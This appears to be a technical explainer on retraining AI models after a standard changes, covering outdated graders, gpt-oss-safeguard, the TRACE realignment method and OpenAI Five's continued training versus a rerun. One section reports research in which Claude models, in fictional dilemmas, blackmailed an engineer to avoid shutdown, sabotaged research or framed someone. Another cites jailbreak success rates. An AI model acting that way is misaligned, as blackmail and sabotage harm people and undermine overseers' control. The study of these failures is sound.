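The graders mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new key. When Lee and colleagues chose replacements that agreed with the grader's memory, the drop almost disappeared, so the cause was a conflict with that memory rather than difficulty with the task. More detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, and larger models were not reliably better. Models trained to reason before answering did much better.

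A revised guideline is probably closer to a plausible replacement than to a random one. It is also true, and a recent grader may already know it. For an older grader, the effect on training can be estimated from the asthma rubric. Let p be the probability that the grader passes answer B on the 2024 treatment criterion, and q the probability that it wrongly passes answer A. If it marks the other criteria correctly, B's average lead is

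(p − q − 0.4) / 2.7

Accuracy in Lee and colleagues' test is the average of p and 1 − q, so p − q is twice the accuracy minus one. A perfect grader gives B a lead of 0.22. The lead is 0.21 at GPT-5's accuracy of 98.1%, but falls to 0.05 at GPT-4o's 77.1%. Below 70%, the outdated answer would score higher on average, even though the rubric is correct. These results come from science questions and may not carry over to asthma. A developer can run the same test at little expense before training by scoring a set of old and new answers under both versions of the rubric.

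### A grader trained to read rules

OpenAI has trained models specifically to apply written rules in content moderation. It released them as gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes with downloadable weights. The user supplies the rules and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks them. The models derive from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that Safety Reasoner lets the company update its rules in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches new models under strict rules, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the models.

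OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the accuracy figures. In the main test, the models received several sets of rules at once, and a result counted as correct only if every label matched. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | Every label correct | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat |
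|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the starting model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% score understates the accuracy on each set of rules. If a test had five sets and the errors were independent, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. Training on the task raised the larger model's score by 14 points. None of these tests measures whether editing a rule changes the labels it should change and leaves the others alone, which is the important question for a revision. The 2022 data comes closest, because OpenAI had to adapt one of its current rules to account for changes since then.

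OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though the report gives no figures for them. It also says that the model needs more time and computation than a classifier because it reads and reasons about the rules. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when examples are scarce, the subject is nuanced and speed matters less than explainable labels.

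Clinical revisions fit that description well, because on the day a guideline changes, a developer has no labelled examples under the new version. A trained classifier's advantage comes only later. The number of grader calls is more of a problem in reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. With 16 answers to each prompt and a separate check of each criterion, one pass through the data would need about 2.4 million calls.

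### The policy still has to learn the new answer

Editing a rubric corrects the reward immediately, but the policy still needs retraining, and the sampling problem remains. If the policy recommends the combination inhaler 1.8% of the time, about three-quarters of groups of 16 answers will lack that recommendation. In those groups, answers that explain inhaler technique score higher, so training on them would make the policy better at explaining the treatment that the guideline no longer recommends.

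Rubrics make it easier to write the missing answers. A developer can show a model the revised criteria, ask for answers that meet them, and use those answers for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning resumes. This works only if the rubrics are up to date. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained with rubrics written without reference answers did worse (32.0% against 35.9%), so a developer who uses a language model to rewrite the rubrics should give it the new guideline or a corrected reference answer.

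### Teaching the reasons instead of the cases

Training on revised cases may change only those cases and similar ones. GPT-4o could state the new age threshold for RSV vaccination and still misapply it to a 72-year-old woman. Training the policy on the text of a standard and the reasons for it might extend the change to more cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, though it concerns ethics rather than medicine. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

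| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, although its conversations were much less like the test. Training on dilemmas close to the test did not improve behaviour on separate audits, but the model trained on advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment.

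Producing the advice data relied heavily on a written standard, Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. In the last step, a Claude model reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without that rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The team also tried selecting examples of similar dilemmas with the preference model they used for RLHF, but this worked even less well than the selection behind the 15% result. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A reward model trained on an old guideline would have the same weakness if it were used to filter new training data.

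In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In smaller models, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. On tests of recall, models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material in chat form. The experiments on teaching models new medical guidance used questions and answers, so documents might work better there too.

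Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their first attempt, training on similar dilemmas, was a narrow fix. But it suggests that their successes with reasons and documents are not yet typical. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, that they worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning.

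These results may also not carry over to a revision. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training had not covered such situations, rather than because earlier training had rewarded the misconduct. After the asthma revision, the developer instead has to reverse something the old reward taught, and these experiments don't test whether explaining the reasons would do that.

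A model can also apply a revision too broadly. If it learned that the main reason for the asthma revision was to reduce severe attacks, it might extend the new advice to an eight-year-old, because it can't infer the rule's age limit from that reason. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on the cases that matter for some narrow problems, and a change of inhaler that applies from age 12 is probably one of them.

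## TRACE: re-reading old preference data under a new standard

TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation) uses a language model to re-grade preference pairs that a developer collected under an old standard. The model applies the new standard to both answers in each pair and sorts the pairs into three groups. The developer then trains the existing policy with a different loss for each group. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) designed the method, described in *The Realignment Problem*, to avoid a new round of human labelling. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a revised version of the paper in 2026. Unlike the continual-learning benchmarks, their experiments include preferences that the new rules reverse.

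### Sorting the old pairs

The grader, which Sen Sharma and colleagues call an oracle, decides whether each answer complies with the new standard. Its two verdicts determine the group. These three invented pairs from the asthma revision each land in a different one:

| Group | Patient, newly diagnosed | Old preferred answer | Complies now? | Old rejected answer | Complies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
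| Invert | Adult | SABA alone | No | As-needed combination inhaler | Yes |
| Punish | Adult | SABA alone, with clear instructions | No | SABA alone, without instructions | No |
| Retain | Child of eight | Regular ICS plus a SABA | Yes | SABA alone | No |

The punish pair shows why a developer can't always swap the label when the preferred answer has become wrong. The annotator chose that answer for its clear instructions, and both answers recommended the same inhaler. Swapping the label would train the model to leave out the instructions while still recommending a SABA alone. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this mistake the False Dichotomy Problem. An answer that lost under the old standard may have lost for a reason the revision didn't affect, so the grader has to check that answer separately.

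Sorting by content also avoids the main drawback of weighting labels by age, because the pair about the eight-year-old keeps its full weight no matter when it was labeled.

When both answers comply with the new standard, Sen Sharma and colleagues put the pair in the retain group, reasoning that it carries no new preference. That is reasonable for a pair of acceptable explanations of inhaler technique. But some revisions allow a new option without ruling out the old one, or change which of two acceptable treatments should come first. If a grader accepts both treatments, TRACE will hold the model to its old choice. Many revisions in ChronoEvo extended advice to more people or changed only its strength or certainty, and a yes-or-no compliance check could miss them.

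### A different loss for each group

Training starts from the policy that the old standard produced, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. Let d(y) be the change in an answer's log probability since training began:

d(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

For an invert pair, with y_p the old preferred answer and y_r the old rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β[d(y_r) − d(y_p)])

This is DPO's loss with the two answers swapped, so it falls as the combination-inhaler answer gains probability relative to the SABA answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues sometimes call this loss IPO, which is the name of a related method with a different formula.

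In the earlier arithmetic, continued training with a corrected reward lowered the SABA's share only from 98.2% to 50%. The inverted loss has no such stopping point, because it keeps falling as the gap between d(y_r) and d(y_p) grows, though its push weakens along the way. At β = 0.3, the value used in the example settings of the method's released code, the push is a little under half its initial strength when the two answers are equally likely, and about a sixth when the SABA's share reaches 1.8%.

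Punish pairs use negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making a model unlearn particular answers. NPO takes DPO's loss and removes the term for the winning answer, leaving only a loser. TRACE applies it to both answers:

−log σ(−β d(y_p)) − log σ(−β d(y_r))

Each term falls as its answer becomes less likely. Gradient ascent, a cruder approach, trains the model to make the bad answer as unlikely as possible, and it can keep pushing long after the answer has become rare. NPO's push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. At β = 0.3, once an answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original level, the push is less than a quarter of its initial strength.

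NPO doesn't give the model a replacement answer. Making two wordings of the SABA advice less likely may make a third wording more likely, or lead the model to refuse. TRACE therefore has an optional step in which a language model writes a compliant answer, y_c, and the model is trained on the pair (y_c, y_p) with y_c as the winner. For the adult with asthma, y_c might recommend the combination inhaler and keep the clear instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that their tests used such corrections without human checks. But the released code lists them as a variant of the main method, so it is not clear how much they contributed to the results.

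On retain pairs, TRACE penalises any change from the reference model:

KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Suppose the reference model recommends regular ICS plus a SABA for the eight-year-old 90% of the time, and training on the adult pairs has cut that to 60%. With only two possible answers, the penalty would be 0.23, and it would return to zero if the model went back to 90%. The penalty applies only to the retain group, so it provides the selective protection that most continual-learning methods lack.

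Sen Sharma and colleagues train only the policy, but a developer with a separate reward model could use the same groups to correct its training labels. The developer would swap the labels on invert pairs and keep those on retain pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss can't penalize both answers in a pair, so each punish pair would need a third answer that complies with the new standard.

### Weighting each correction

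TRACE also gives some corrections more weight than others, using an estimate from an earlier method, Unlearning to Align (U2A). *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced U2A to align models using only bad answers, which are cheaper to collect than good ones. In a test on Llama 2 with 150 random groups of 32 bad answers each, unlearning some groups made the model's alignment worse. U2A therefore estimates how much alignment would improve from unlearning each bad answer, and concentrates on the answers that would help most.

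TRACE's weight for pair i is a dot product of two gradients:

w_i = g_J · g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, and g_J is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of pairs labelled under the new standard. A positive weight means a small step to correct the pair should also improve the model on the batch. The full estimate includes the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for a language model, so TRACE replaces the inverse with a constant.

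A model with two weights shows how this works. Let g_J be (−0.8, 0.6), and take three pairs:

| Pair's gradient | Dot product with g_J | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | −0.36 | 0 |

The final weights follow Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, the project page for the ICML version. It sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The preprint's formula had applied weights only to the punish pairs, and the new version extends them to the invert pairs. The complete loss is then

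Σ w_i × (loss on conflict pair i) + α × Σ KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where the conflict pairs are the invert and punish groups, the second sum covers the retain group, and α sets the strength of the protection.

TRACE checks new gradients against data labelled under the new standard, whereas the projection rule in HPSv3++ checks them against old data. TRACE's approach makes much more sense after a standard has been reversed.

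The weighting could still fail in medicine. It favours corrections that agree with the average correction, so a revision that affects only a few pairs might get almost no weight. The example settings use a batch of 100 pairs, 33 of them from the invert group. If a change to one rare drug accounted for one invert pair in 500, the batch would have only about a 6% chance of including such a pair.

The batch also contains some mismatched comparisons. For each punish pair, the published algorithm sets the old preferred answer against a compliant answer picked at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the question that answer was written for. A question about an adult's inhaler could get a compliant answer about copyright as its new preferred answer.

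Giving the most weight to pairs with the largest dot products may also be a mistake. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) scores pairs with a similar influence estimate and finds that those in the middle of the range are the most useful, while those at both extremes tend to be low quality. The paper studies ordinary preference training, but it suggests that developers should at least inspect the highest-weighted pairs before trusting them.

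### The rules in the experiments

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on two rule changes. Both changes concern safety, mostly when a model should refuse, and neither covers questions like which treatment a doctor should prescribe.

One experiment used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about safety. The old rules required the grader to reject harmful answers in 19 categories, such as privacy breaches, physical harm and harm to mental health. The new rules rank the categories in four tiers and allow exceptions for education, scholarship, journalism, legal analysis and therapy. They also add requirements, including acknowledging uncertainty and considering different cultural perspectives. In one example, a user asks for help with severe anxiety. The old model refuses and refers the user to a professional,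 while the updated one suggests breathing exercises, talking to friends and seeing a professional if the anxiety persists.

To create a test with known answers, the team built SynthValueBench from 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using 20,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one answer that followed the old rules and one that broke them. The team reviewed 500 pairs by hand.

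| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Intended group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | Refuse to help | Unchanged | Retain |
| Intellectual property | Refuse to infringe | Unchanged | Retain |
| Personal attacks | Never insult or demean | Give sharp, even confrontational criticism when asked, but not hatefully | Invert |
| Public health | Refuse specific medical advice and refer to a professional | Also refuse to discuss alternative medicine or homeopathy | Punish |

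Applying the rules doesn't always put a pair in its intended group. An insult that GPT-4o wrote to break the old rule may be hateful rather than usefully critical, so both answers in that pair could be wrong. "Please see your doctor" still complies with the stricter public health rule, so many of those pairs would belong in the retain group. A developer can handle such cases by sorting each pair separately, but not by assigning groups by subject.

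### How well it worked

The full retraining comparison, DPO-Gold, applies ordinary DPO to a complete set of labels revised for the new rules. The table combines the preprint's results with the latest figures Sen Sharma and colleagues published with their code for the ICML version.

| Measure | Before the update | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new rules | – | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
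| GPQA (hard science questions) | 31.6% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 81.4% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.4% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| Successful attacks: harmful request inside a story | – | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Successful attacks: instructions not to refuse | – | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

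The preprint reported the same agreement figure for TRACE on SynthValueBench, but 54.7% for U2A and 100% for full retraining, apparently because it used the retrained model as the reference. The newer figure of 73.8% for full retraining is more informative, because it shows that TRACE was only 3.6 points behind and that more than a quarter of the retrained model's answers still broke the new rules.

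Human annotators saw a larger difference between TRACE and full retraining. They compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and chose the one that best followed the new rules. They preferred full retraining to TRACE 68.2% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on SynthValueBench. They preferred TRACE to U2A, which is plain unlearning, 81.8% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF and 85.3% on SynthValueBench.

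U2A is also a fairly weak baseline for this task because it learns only from bad answers, whereas an inverted pair also supplies a good one. Feng and colleagues found that U2A had no significant advantage over DPO for Llama 2 on safety data, and concluded that a model must learn what to generate as well as what to avoid. A better test of TRACE's sorting is to compare it with DPO trained on the grader's relabelled pairs without TRACE's groups or weights. With 20,000 pairs, Llama's agreement with the new rules was 52.2% under this version of DPO and 70.7% under TRACE. With only 5,000 pairs, TRACE reached 55.9%.

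Sen Sharma and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Version | Agreement with the new rules | MMLU | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 70.7% | 70.2% | 27.3% |
| NPO on every pair, without sorting | 58.1% | 70.2% | 24.6% |
| No KL term on retained pairs | 71.5% | 64.1% | 29.8% |
| No impact weights | 62.8% | 69.5% | 32.1% |

Sorting contributed the most to agreement. Removing the KL term raised agreement slightly but lowered MMLU by six points, so keeping the term is worth the slightly lower agreement. The version without sorting resisted attacks best, perhaps because a model trained only to suppress answers refuses more often, including when the new rules call for a reply.

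The preprint describes TRACE's losses on general benchmarks as negligible, which is fair for MMLU and GSM8K but not for HellaSwag. The HellaSwag score fell by 3.2 points in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, well outside the 95% confidence intervals, and by 4.1 points in the SynthValueBench experiment. The ICML version acknowledges the 3.2-point drop and calls it a favourable trade for better compliance. None of these benchmarks measures whether a medical model still gives the right regimen for an eight-year-old.

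TRACE left models much less resistant to adversarial prompts than full retraining did. When an attacker wrapped a harmful request in a story, TRACE's models complied 27.3% of the time, about 2.4 times the rate for full retraining. A caption in the preprint calls the two "nearly indistinguishable", although the main text acknowledges that TRACE fell short. The ICML version reports the same figures. Doctors are unlikely to attack a medical model, but the gap suggests the new behaviour is less dependable when a question takes an unfamiliar form.

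The preprint also probably describes its main evaluation backwards. It states that the team applied TRACE to the model trained on the new rules, to see whether it could recover the model trained on the old ones. In the next paragraph, however, annotators choose the answers that best follow the new rules. If both were true, a method that worked perfectly would score badly. The released code sorts the old pairs under the new rules and tests for compliance with those rules, which suggests that the goal was to recover the model trained on the new rules.

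In the released code, GPT-4o, not people, makes the revised labels for the "full retraining" comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF. When both answers break the new rules, the old label stays, so DPO-Gold still learns to prefer one wrong answer to another. Retraining on labels revised by experts might beat TRACE by more than DPO-Gold does.

### A reliable grader

TRACE replaces human annotators with a grader, so the grader's mistakes in interpreting the new standard directly affect training. Grading 20,000 pairs takes 40,000 verdicts. Suppose each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Of 100 pairs that should be inverted, TRACE would invert 81, retain 10 and punish 9. The 10 retained pairs would preserve the outdated advice, and the 9 punished pairs would train the model against the correct answer as well as the wrong one.

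Sen Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of random mistakes by flipping some of the sorting labels:

| Flipped labels | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

TRACE tolerates random labeling errors reasonably well, and with a fifth of the labels flipped it still beats U2A with none flipped. But a grader that misreads a guideline will make the same mistake repeatedly. If it still applies the 2017 asthma advice and accepts a SABA alone, it will put every such pair in the retain group. Even if its overall error rate were below 1%, the KL term would then preserve the recommendation that the developer wanted to remove. GPT-4o is the grader in TRACE's released code, and Lee and colleagues found that it often rejected answers that matched a new answer key when the key contradicted what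 it had learned in training. GPT-4o also scores agreement with the new rules in the final test, so it could make the same mistake there without anyone noticing.

Scoring a few old and new answers first, as with a rubric grader, should reveal the problem before any sorting begins.

### Old data that contain the new answer

The method also needs the original preference pairs, and some of the answers in them must be acceptable under the new standard. SynthValueBench makes this second condition easy to meet, because every prompt has an answer that GPT-4o wrote to break the old rules, and the new rules on personal attacks require something close to that answer.

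Ordinary preference data may contain far fewer pairs that TRACE can invert. Suppose an early model recommended the SABA alone nine times in ten, and the developer sampled both answers in each pair from it. About 81% of the pairs would contain two SABA answers, 18% one of each, and 1% two combination inhalers. If annotators followed the 2017 guideline, TRACE could invert only the 18% with one of each. The 81% with two SABA answers would go to the punish group, which Sen Sharma and colleagues expect to be a small fraction of the data. If the early model had recommended the SABA 99 times in 100, TRACE could invert only about 2% of the pairs.

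The language model's corrections could fill that gap, but the developer would then be generating new training data for most of the affected questions, and someone with medical training should check it. If a drug came to market after the developer collected the pairs, there would be no pairs about it to invert. Old pairs seem least likely to help with additions, the most common kind of revision in ChronoEvo.

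### Changing the strength of the old reward

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that a developer without the old pairs might consider, since it needs no preference labels, only the model before and after its reward training. The method blends the two models' scores for each next token, giving weight λ to the trained model and 1 − λ to the starting one, and trains the starting model to imitate the blend. This approximates what the original reward would have produced with a KL penalty of β/λ. Applied repeatedly, the method cut the length of a small reasoning model's answers by 54.6% with little or no loss of accuracy on three mathematics tests. A second version adds a layer to the model so that users can adjust λ at runtime, but it needs more memory. However, λ controls only how strongly the old reward applies, and neither version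 uses the revised standard. In the asthma arithmetic, setting λ to 0.5 would reduce the SABA's share from 98.2% to 88%, and setting it to 0 would return the share to its original 50%. A λ of −1 would reach 1.8%, the same as a rerun with the corrected reward, but it would also reverse everything else the model had learned from the old reward, including the advice for eight-year-olds.

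## OpenAI Five: twenty changes to a running system, and what a rerun costs

TRACE continues from the existing policy, as most continual-learning methods do, because retraining from scratch seems too expensive. Developers rarely publish the cost of both continuing and retraining for the same system. The clearest measurement comes from a video game and is now several years old. Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2 while Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules and OpenAI changed the network. OpenAI then trained a second system from scratch with the final rules and network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports the cost and skill of both systems.

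In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete to destroy a building in each other's base. Copies of one policy, a network with about 159 million weights, controlled all five heroes on OpenAI's team. The policy learned by playing against itself and, in a fifth of its games, against older versions of itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

The training setup changed for three reasons. Valve released new versions of the game, and the policy had to play the latest one to compete with people. The developers had started with a simplified game and kept adding items and actions. They also changed the policy's inputs, training settings and architecture as they learned what worked. An appendix lists 25 successful changes under 15 dates, which fits the paper's count of over twenty. The reward changed much less. The team wrote it at the start and made only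 minor adjustments when new game versions came out.

### Changing the network without changing its play

A network can't simply keep training if its inputs or layers change size. The team therefore converted the old network into a new one that played just as well, then resumed training. They called this surgery. When only the architecture changes, the new policy π̂ has to match the old one exactly on every observation o:

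π̂(o) = π(o)

One entry in the appendix, from October 2018, gave the policy timers for when neutral creatures and runes (temporary power-ups) would next appear. The network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. Surgery extends that matrix with zeros for the new inputs:

Ŵ = [W 0]

Suppose a unit in the network has weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for two inputs, whose values are 2 and 1. Its output is 0.8. If the team adds a timer with a value of 3 and a weight of zero, the output is still 0.8, so the policy plays as before. Training can still change the new weight, because its gradient is the timer's value multiplied by the gradient at the unit's output. If the timer helps the policy choose better moves, training will move the weight away from zero.

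When the team added units inside the network, they gave them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the new units had no effect on the rest of the network at first. If both sets of weights had started at zero, neither would have received a gradient. No exact method worked when the team doubled the size of the policy's memory in August 2018, because the memory feeds back into itself. They instead used small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the policy's skill.

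Rule changes required less engineering. For a new version of Dota 2, the team could often switch the training games over and let the policy adapt. They phased in riskier changes by gradually raising the share of affected games from 0% to 100%. One such change let the policy, instead of a hand-written script, decide when to use buyback, in which a dead hero pays to return to the game. When the team made this change all at once, the policy used buyback badly, then adapted the rest of its strategy to games full of bad buybacks. Phasing the change in prevented this. If the policy's skill fell, the team reverted the change and tried again more slowly.

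Revising a guideline doesn't change a language model's inputs or layers, so its developer would rarely need the matrix part of surgery. Surgery also preserves all old behaviour at the moment of conversion, including behaviour that the change has made worse, which later training is left to correct.

### Four times cheaper, but weaker

The team called the second system Rerun. Berner and colleagues measure computing in PFlops/s-days. One PFlops/s-day is the computing done by running a million billion operations per second for a day.

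| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continued through over twenty surgeries | From scratch on the final game and network |
| Duration | Ten months | Two months |
| Computing (PFlops/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

The paper gives conflicting dates for Rerun. The main text lists it as running from 18 May to 12 June 2019, less than four weeks, but also gives its length as two months. An appendix gives the end date as 12 July, which fits the two months. The training schedule also includes a change of settings on day 42, so the June date is probably an error.

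Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. By the same calculation, the restarts would have used 3,000 PFlops/s-days of computing, about four times what OpenAI Five used. They call the comparison naive because a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes. An early restart might also have taken longer than Rerun, which benefited from settings the team had spent ten months finding, but it would have had a weaker system to match.

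If the first 150 units would have been necessary anyway, the other 620 average roughly 31 for each of the twenty changes, or about a fifth of a rerun. All these figures count only computation on the chips that updated the policy's weights, which accounted for about 30% of spending. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing moves.

Continuing also let the team move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG, which would have been impossible with a two-month restart. But OpenAI Five eventually levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. For a system that changes every two weeks, these results favour continuing through most changes and restarting occasionally. They don't show how often to restart, because the team restarted only once.

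### Why did the continued system level off?

Berner and colleagues report the plateau without identifying its cause. The network may have partly lost its ability to learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. After long training on changing data, a network can learn new material more slowly than a fresh network of the same size. Some of its units may stop responding to any input, or its weights may grow so large that further updates have little effect. Loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, since a network can retain its old skills and still be slow to acquire new ones.

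The comparison with Rerun can't show whether this happened, because the two systems differed in more than their starting weights. OpenAI Five had trained for months with experimental settings, including some that the team chose in a hurry before a tournament in August 2018, while Rerun followed a simpler schedule. OpenAI Five also finished with a learning rate of one millionth, a fifth of Rerun's lowest, and a lower rate makes each update smaller. A clean test would train both networks on the same new task with the same settings and compare how quickly they learned it.

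Leftover inputs may also have contributed. Early in the project, the team briefly varied how much teammates shared their rewards, and let the policy observe the current level through 128 learned numbers. They soon abandoned the experiment, but surgery couldn't easily remove inputs, so the numbers stayed in the network. Someone later found that with all of them set to zero, the policy beat the unmodified version about 55% of the time. The team suspected that training had missed this improvement because it barely affected the detailed reward, which also counted things like gold and kills. The neutral row of the asthma table shows the same problem.

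The 50% limit from the asthma arithmetic does not explain the plateau, because OpenAI Five's training settings include no KL penalty. The limit may also matter less for some recent language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports a penalty strength of only 0.001 for a related 32-billion-parameter model. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

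Retraining from scratch has its own risks. When the team trained Rerun with every item available from the beginning, the Divine Rapier reduced the policy's skill. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. In OpenAI Five's training, the Rapier had appeared only after the heroes were already sharing their rewards fully, which may have made its effects easier to learn. When the team repeated the run without the Rapier, skill kept improving. A developer who retrains a language model from scratch on the final standard could likewise find that the original order of training had mattered.

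### What reinforcement learning costs for language models

Restarting a large game-playing system was expensive at the time. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that an independent researcher would have needed about $3.2 million to replicate AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system from the same period, excluding tuning and evaluation. Published figures for language models are often lower, partly because these runs start from a model whose pretraining is already paid for.

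*DeepSeek-R1* gives one of the most detailed cost breakdowns. Assuming each H800 chip rents for $2 an hour, training the experimental model R1-Zero cost $202,000, creating fine-tuning data cost $10,000, and training R1 itself cost $82,000. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that a full reinforcement learning run for a model with 456 billion parameters took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $534,700 in rent. Smaller models cost much less. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists runs for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that took about three days on four chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rate, each run would cost less than $600.

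Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the largest run here for a small model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports only 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning behind its released model.

| Training | GPU-hours | Chip | Published cost |
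|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, one run | 240–288 | H200 | – |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, released run | 763 | H200 | – |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 only | 41,000 | H800 | $82,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, all listed stages | 147,000 | H800 | $294,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 100,000 | GB200 | – |
| *MiniMax-M1*, full run | About 258,000 | H800 | $534,700 |

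The chips differ in speed and price, so the GPU-hours are only roughly comparable. Model size doesn't explain the range either, since the runs at 7 or 8 billion parameters differ by a factor of more than 300. Much depends on how long the developer chooses to train.

The compute needed for a rerun also depends on how far back it has to go. For the Indic model, supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 GPU-hours, more than 22 times as many as reinforcement learning. The developer can repeat only the reinforcement learning if a revision affects only the reward, but may have to repeat the fine-tuning as well if its demonstrations contain the old recommendation.

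For some developers, reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at only 3.75% of its pretraining computing. But *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the programming-tools company Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that this later training used more computing than pretraining had. A developer in that position who reused only the pretrained model would still have to repeat most of the computing, so continuing from the latest policy becomes more attractive.

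Cursor seems to combine the two approaches. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes continued training on users' reactions to the deployed model, which can produce a new version every five hours. For a bigger update, Cursor appears to have gone back to an earlier model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, the same open model it used for Composer 2.

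### Forecasting which option will win

OpenAI's team learned that Rerun was better only by training it. Khatri and colleagues offer a way to find out earlier. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as computing increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

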